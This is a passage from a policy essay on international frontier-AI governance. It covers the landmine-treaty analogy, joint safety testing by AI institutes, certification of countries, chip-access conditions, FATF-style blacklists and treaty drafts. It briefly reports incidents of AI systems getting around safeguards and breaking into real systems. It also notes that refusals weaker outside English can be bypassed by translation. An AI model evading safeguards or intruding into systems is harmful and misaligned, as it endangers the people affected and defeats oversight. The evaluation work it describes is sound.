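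About 60 states, close to a third of all states, supported a ban on landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. This fits the predicted tipping point well, but it isn't an independent test, because Finnemore and Sikkink used landmines as one of their examples. France and the United Kingdom, which had both produced mines, joined the ban, while the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never did.

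In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), Adam Bower argues that a treaty the great powers have not joined can change standards of behavior even for countries outside it. There is good evidence of this for landmines. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the number of countries that produce mines has fallen from over 50 to about a dozen. For long periods the United States, which has not joined, restricted its own use and paid for more mine clearance than any other country, though it sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in 2024.

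The countries that felt most threatened then abandoned the norm. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which never joined and has used mines heavily in Ukraine. Ukraine told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text doesn't provide for suspension. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in, as did about 160 other countries.

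The Mine Ban Treaty restrained these countries' armies for years, so their withdrawals don't show that it had failed. But they suggest that a norm without the great powers is weakest when a country outside it becomes dangerous. Finland joined in 2012 and gave up its mines, then decided to withdraw within a few years of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A promise to hold back a powerful AI system could face the same pressure if signatories thought a rival outside the agreement was about to build one.

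Landmines also differ from frontier AI in ways that make Bower's argument harder to apply. Almost any army can use mines, so each country that joined the ban removed some, and even a small country's membership saved lives. Sierra Leone's promise not to build a dangerous AI model has no such effect, because it couldn't build one. Mines are also cheap and have substitutes, so restraint was easier for the American military than it would be with a technology that the US government considers central to its competition with China.

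Small states' promises about AI would be more like the mine ban if they covered things those states control, such as large training runs in the Emirates or chip rental in Malaysia. Each such promise would add some protection even if nobody else signed.

### What Singapore, Kenya and Slovenia have contributed

Small countries can also help by doing technical or diplomatic work that larger ones find difficult. In April 2025, Singapore, which has good relations with both Washington and Beijing, hosted more than 100 AI researchers from 11 countries, including people from leading American developers and Chinese universities. The meeting produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for assessing AI risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release.

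A list of priorities doesn't oblige anyone to fund the research. But scientists from rival countries need somewhere to meet, and Singapore was probably more comfortable for many of them than California or Beijing. Small states often host these meetings because hosting depends more on the trust of both sides than on power.

Slovenia used its seat on the UN Security Council in a similar way. On 31 December 2025, the last day of its two-year term, it issued a statement on AI and international security with France, Denmark and Greece. The Stimson Center notes that the statement took no position on how to govern AI, because members disagree about whether the council should have any role. The statement kept the subject open for later meetings. The council met on AI in September 2026, but there is no evidence that the statement caused that meeting.

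Kenya and Singapore also belong to the international network of AI safety institutes, which the United States launched in late 2024 with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Kraus describes how the British and American institutes later dropped "safety" from their names, and how the American one gained the job of guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation. The network now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the Paris signatories cited the network as a way to make evaluations more comparable.

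The network's members have tested models together several times. In the first exercise, testers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same evaluations on one of Meta's Llama models and found that small differences in method could change the results. Unless laboratories use the same methods, a developer facing a rule based on tests could look for the laboratory whose methods produce the best score.

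Singapore led a later exercise that used more than 6,000 translated prompts to test two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts covered five areas: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. An AI system graded the answers, and speakers of the languages checked the grades. The models' safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and the automated grades needed human correction.

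In a third exercise, in 2025, members tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and skill at cyberattacks. They mostly learned about testing methods, such as how much the settings and the number of attempts affect an agent's score.

Kenya's role in the language tests shows what a rule-taking country can add. Developers in California have fewer Kiswahili speakers to notice when a refusal that works in English fails in Kiswahili, and anyone with a translation program can get around a safeguard that fails in one language.

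However, the published exercises used models that developers had already released, so the results came too late to affect those releases. The American and British institutes test unreleased frontier models through separate arrangements with developers, which don't automatically give Kenya or Singapore access.

### Whether outside pressure on developers backfires

*How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, an essay by AI policy writer Anton Leicht that was online by February 2026, argues that countries outside the United States and China should stop trying to influence how those two develop AI. He uses "middle powers" to mean roughly everyone from the EU's members to smaller states with some economic weight.

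His first objection is that the pressure doesn't work. He thinks parts of the EU's rules for general-purpose AI are well designed but doubts that the EU could enforce them if they became a real burden, because developers would ask Washington for help. Such rules spread most easily when they are technical and obscure, as he believes the EU's privacy law was at first. AI is now too prominent for officials to develop them quietly. He expects UN declarations to do even worse, since no American government would let foreigners dictate what it does with AI.

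Leicht also thinks the attempts do harm. American opponents can dismiss safety rules as European imports, and the US government becomes less willing to sign anything when others announce a plan to constrain it from outside. Campaigners lose credibility at home because they ask their own governments to use scarce leverage on a global cause. He would rather see these countries defend themselves against AI misuse, protect their economies from losing income and power to foreign developers, and prevent conflicts that AI might set off.

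Conjecture, a London AI safety company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, propose almost the opposite. In Leicht's account, they want middle powers to act together and threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure if necessary to stop dangerous development. He credits them with honesty about how much force the plan would need, but calls it impossible to win support for, because it offers no way to back out and greatly rewards any country that defects.

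The tax haven model, in which the last holdout gains most, supports Leicht's argument about defection. A country that refused to join the coalition could offer itself to American developers as the safe place to build. Threatening a nuclear-armed ally with sabotage would also create new dangers, which a plan to reduce risk would have to weigh against its benefits.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but that together they can keep meaningful technological choices. A Chatham House paper on AI sovereignty describes four strategies for middle powers (specialize, align, share or hedge) and suggests that they can gain influence by shaping standards and governing access. Pooling compute or research could reduce a country's dependence on one supplier, but a group could use that independence to buy cheaper models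 with weaker safeguards.

Events since early 2026 have partly contradicted Leicht's predictions. He expected AI's prominence to make outside regulation harder, yet 20 countries publicly called for mandatory testing in September, after incidents in which AI systems got around safeguards and broke into real systems. Eight days later, the White House announced its own safety accord with six American companies. The timing is evidence against a strong backlash, though it doesn't show that the call influenced the accord. The EU has so far mainly used its new powers to request information, so Leicht's prediction about burdensome enforcement hasn't really been tested.

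Other events fit Leicht's argument better. The United States sent a cabinet member to the Paris discussions but did not sign. Its accord is voluntary and domestic, and its June order against Anthropic came from American security concerns. No one has traced a change in American policy to a foreign declaration. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did accept the shutdown promise in Paris, which is more than one would expect from Leicht's essay, but as far as is known, they did not have to change their plans to do so.

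The Conjecture and ControlAI proposal has gained little. The Call for Control showed that governments with real leverage, such as the Netherlands with its chip-making machines, share some of the concern. But none threatened to use it, and most signatories had not joined even the voluntary Paris text by the day after the meeting.

Britain's offer to share its evaluators is the most encouraging development for Brookings's case, because it lets countries pool a scarce skill without confronting anyone. The American chip rule of November is evidence against it, because Singapore was put on the list of countries with a high risk of diversion despite its work in the safety network and its signature on the Call for Control.

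## Conditions on market and chip access: could haven remedies work for frontier AI

A government can sign a declaration and then do nothing. The remedies that changed how havens behaved penalized inaction, usually by putting conditions on something the haven or its customers needed, such as entry to a port. A similar remedy for frontier AI would put conditions on access to large markets, advanced chips or both.

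### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, made the most detailed proposal of this kind. They want governments to set up an International AI Organization that certifies countries rather than developers. It would work in four steps:

1. The organization sets minimum safety standards, working with national regulators and companies.
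2. Each country turns the standards into law, and its own regulator licenses developers, large models and data centers.
3. The organization audits the country, checking both the law and the regulator's ability to enforce it.
4. Certified countries ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

For example, a country might have to license every model trained with more than 10^24 operations and every data center with more than 1,000 advanced chips. The first threshold is low enough to cover South Korea's K-EXAONE and Abu Dhabi's Falcon 180B. The second would miss a site with 999 Nvidia H100s, which could reach 10^24 operations in about 39 days at 30% of full speed. The developer would still need a license for the model, but the site's operator would have no duty to report it.

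*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes an older rule with a similar gap. A 1967 treaty banned countries from placing nuclear weapons in orbit but didn't cover a Soviet missile system that came down before completing a full orbit.

Under the certification plan, each government would inspect its own developers, so an American company wouldn't have to show its methods to foreign inspectors. A small country without qualified staff could ask the organization to monitor companies on its behalf, though its own authorities would still impose any penalties.

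Trager and colleagues also suggest certifying only countries that impose the trade restrictions. Each government would normally prefer others to bear the cost of punishing a haven, but under this rule, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certification. The arrangement could break down quickly, though, if one of the largest markets left.

The import ban looks hard to enforce. Customs officers can't tell whether a car's designers used a model from an uncertified country, and downloaded software doesn't pass through customs. The ban might also face a challenge at the World Trade Organization, where a government may have to show that no reasonable alternative would restrict trade less. Trager and colleagues think well-designed restrictions would probably survive if they followed an agreed international standard.

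Chips are easier to withhold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. It would start with a registry of chips, then add random audits and on-chip security features. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while the nuclear goods that exporting countries jointly control each have 6 to 59 manufacturers.

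Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and American regulators make their own assessments against the agency's standards. In 2021 the United States downgraded Mexico, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding American routes but let them keep the ones they had. Mexico regained its rating in 2023 after reforming its aviation law.

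### What financial blacklists achieved

The closest working precedent comes from banking. The G7 governments founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Assessors from other countries check whether a country has the required laws and how well it achieves 11 practical outcomes, such as confiscating criminals' money.

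A country that does badly usually gets about a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, FATF puts it on a public grey list and agrees on an action plan with its government. The most serious cases go on a much shorter blacklist, where Myanmar joined Iran and North Korea in 2022. FATF tells its members to apply extra checks to business with blacklisted countries. It doesn't ask for the same checks on grey-listed countries, but many banks treat those countries as riskier anyway.

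In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker than others to make terrorist financing a crime in the way FATF required. International banks moved money away from listed countries, which made it costly for governments to delay. The effect was stronger in countries that depended more on international finance.

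In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. FATF doesn't choose countries at random, so other problems may explain part of that drop, and diplomatic pressure may explain some of the new laws.

AI financing may already respond in the same way. Banks halted deals for Malaysian data centers ahead of November's American chip rule. If a respected body listed countries that failed to oversee large training runs, lenders, insurers and cloud companies might reduce their business there even if no government ordered them to.

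New laws don't guarantee enforcement, however. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but they warn that trends in money laundering are hard to measure. FATF's 2022 review found that 52% of countries had adequate laws for identifying the real owners of companies, while only 9% were effective in practice.

Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms followed these rules for their book *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as customers, they asked more than 3,700 firms around the world to set up anonymous companies. In nearly half of the replies, firms didn't ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. FATF rated American rules on company ownership as non-compliant in 2016 but didn't grey-list the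 country.

Poor countries have suffered much of the harm. Closing every account linked to a risky country can be cheaper for a bank than checking each customer, but it can cut off charities and migrants who send money home. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of many money-transfer firms, including one that Somali families relied on. FATF announced in 2024 that it would concentrate on richer countries and larger financial centers, and give the poorest countries more time to improve.

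An AI list could avoid some of this harm from the start by covering only countries with enough chips for a large training run.

### How likely punishment has to be

A country has a reason to stop acting as a haven when:

Probability of enforcement × loss if punished > gain from lax rules

Suppose a country earns 3 from hosting developers under lax rules and would lose 20 if other countries cut off its chip supply. The threat deters the country only if the probability of enforcement exceeds 3/20, or 15%. At 10%, the expected loss is only 2, so the country does better to keep its lax rules, but at 20% the expected loss is 4 and it does better to drop them.

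A 15% chance is harder to achieve than it may sound, because somebody has to notice the violation and the chip suppliers then have to act. If the chance that a violation is detected is 50% and the chance of a response once it is detected is 25%, the overall probability is 12.5%, which is too low.

The required probability also changes with the market:

| Situation | Gain from lax rules | Loss if punished | Enforcement must exceed |
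|---|---|---|---|
| Every supplier would cut the country off | 3 | 20 | 15% |
| Another supplier would replace half of the lost chips | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| Other hosts tighten their rules and their customers move here | 8 | 20 | 40% |

The second situation could arise if China exported enough good chips to replace some American ones. The third is the last-haven problem from the tax treaties.

A mild penalty can deter a haven better than a severe one if governments are more willing to use it. Cutting off chips to a country that hosts American data centers would also hurt American companies, so the chance of it happening might be only 10%. If the country would lose 20 units from a cutoff, its expected loss would be 2. Delaying the next shipment might make it lose only 5 units, but if the chance of a delay were 80%, the expected loss would be 4. Mexico's aviation downgrade was a milder penalty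 of this kind.

The United States also uses its control of chips for other purposes, such as limiting China's military capabilities and rewarding defense partners. If it needs the UAE's help against Iran, it probably won't delay a chip shipment over a missing safety report. The officials who gain from lax hosting may also not be the ones a chip cutoff would hurt. If so, even a cutoff probability above 15% might not deter them.

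### What happens to countries that don't sign

Certification assumes that most countries will want to join. Some treaty proposals go further and say what members should do about those that refuse.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the strictest of these, a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of every cluster of more than 16 H100s. Its aim is to stop anyone from building an AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so.

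Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. Those countries could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor their use, but members could ban that too. MIRI's *Summary* says members wouldn't have to enforce the ban on outsiders themselves but would have to "assist, or not impede" reasonable efforts to enforce it.

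If a country outside the treaty still seemed to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then, as a last resort, sabotage or attack its data centers. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defense. But a treaty can't take away the rights of a country that hasn't signed it, and many governments would regard a preventive strike as illegal. Members could also mistake a data center running a chatbot for a superintelligence project, and attacking it could start a war.

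*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a milder agreement among China and NATO members. Finke expects them to press other countries to join but assumes that some with modest AI capabilities might stay out. If one of those outsiders obtained enough chips to catch up, a member could withdraw with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest-built frontier data center so far took about four months to construct.

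This clause gives a haven influence over the whole agreement. If one outsider gets close enough to the frontier, members may leave and resume larger training runs, even if the outsider never builds anything dangerous. Members would therefore have a strong reason to find out where chips are going before anyone starts construction.

The pacing proposals of autumn 2026 focus more on the United States and China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on risks can keep up. He also worries that holding back entirely could leave the technology to authoritarian powers. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

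If the throttling relied on chip controls, third countries could weaken the threat by reselling chips to China or renting them to Chinese developers. They may also dislike how Americans make the case. In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser argues that Amodei's harsh language about China is unlikely to win the collective response he wants. The adviser also asks how Western democracies would respond independently of China, which matters a great deal if a slowdown depends on who hosts the chips.

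### Where the comparison with tax and shipping fails

| | Corporate tax | Shipping | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moves | Profits on paper | A ship's registration | Rented computing, new data centers and copies of models; rarely a whole developer |
| How fast | As soon as companies sign the contracts | Often within days | Minutes to copy a model, but a year or more to build most large data centers |
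| Who controls access | Countries where the multinational has its parent or operates | Countries with busy ports | The United States through chips; the EU through its market |
| How outsiders see violations | Tax returns and company accounts | Inspectors board the ship | Chip records, electricity use and satellite images, which reveal little about what a model can do |
| Harm one haven can do | Lost revenue, some of which governments can recover | Deaths and pollution, mostly near the accident | Possibly worldwide and permanent |

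The small number of frontier developers makes control easier. Regulators could talk to every leading AI developer within a week, whereas port officers have to keep track of thousands of ships. When a government already has authority over a developer, regulating that developer directly is simpler than certifying every country where it does business. Certification is more useful for countries that host large clusters for foreign customers or have new developers of their own.

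Chip scarcity also helps, because a supplier can refuse a sale before anyone trains a dangerous model. The minimum tax and port inspections, by contrast, work after a company has booked its profit or a ship has sailed. But scarcity may not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years 37 chips could do what once took 1,000. They think intelligence agencies could probably find a data center with 10,000 H100s, aren't sure about one with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be very hard to find.

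Chip controls do much less once a developer has published a model's weights. People can run copies on far less hardware than it took to train the model, and denying chips to the developer's country won't delete those copies. Scher and colleagues accept that members couldn't stop people from using models already released, though they think members could prevent large-scale retraining. Certification would therefore have to require safety tests before release.

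Irreversible harm also makes deterrence less reliable. Shipping regulators could learn from accidents and tighten the rules for the next ship. A 20% chance of enforcement might deter most governments, but a single government that underestimates the risk of punishment might let someone steal or release a dangerous model. That could be enough to cause a disaster, which a later chip cutoff wouldn't undo. Security checks before chips arrive are therefore more useful than the threat of punishment afterwards.

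The rule-makers may also be the laxest countries on some points. No US federal law requires frontier developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, so the country might fail a strict certification audit. Other countries would then have to ban American AI products, and they could hardly punish the United States by withholding chips that American companies design. Governments would more likely lower the standard until the United States passed. The lower standard could still improve security and reporting in host countries, but it wouldn't make American developers more careful at home.

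### Would certification entrench the rule-makers?

A country that fails certification could lose chips, investment and customers, so whoever writes the standards would have great power over it. Rule-makers could use that power to protect their own companies, for example by requiring security that only large developers can afford. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China would initially be the only voting members of the governing council. A medium-sized training run in Kenya would need written approval from inspectors representing both countries. Either country could also block a surprise inspection of its own data centers, because the council would have to approve the inspection unanimously.

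One option is to give certified countries something valuable in return. Trager and colleagues want an international body to share safe AI technology and help poorer countries build their regulators. Under the MIRI draft, members could buy chips with a presumption of approval. Such promises are easy to break, so a fixed delivery date or guaranteed computing time would protect a certified country better than a general commitment to share benefits.

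Another reply is to give rule-taking countries a vote. Trager and colleagues suggest including countries without frontier developers on the board, but they also warn that powerful states may not join unless they have extra influence. They mention permanent seats, consensus and votes weighted by GDP.

A double majority would be a compromise. Suppose 60 countries belong to the organization and five of them have 90% of the chips. A new standard would need support from at least 31 members and from members that together hold more than half of the chips. The other 55 countries could block a standard written only for the largest powers, but they couldn't impose one on those powers.

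The drawback is delay, because either group could stop an urgent update. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by letting the head of its technical body change some thresholds immediately for 30 days while the council decides whether to keep the change.

Rule-taking countries should also compare certification with the current system. The United States put Singapore on its list of high-risk countries for chip diversion without giving Singapore a vote. A certification body with published criteria, outside auditors and a right of appeal would at least tell a country how to get off such a list.
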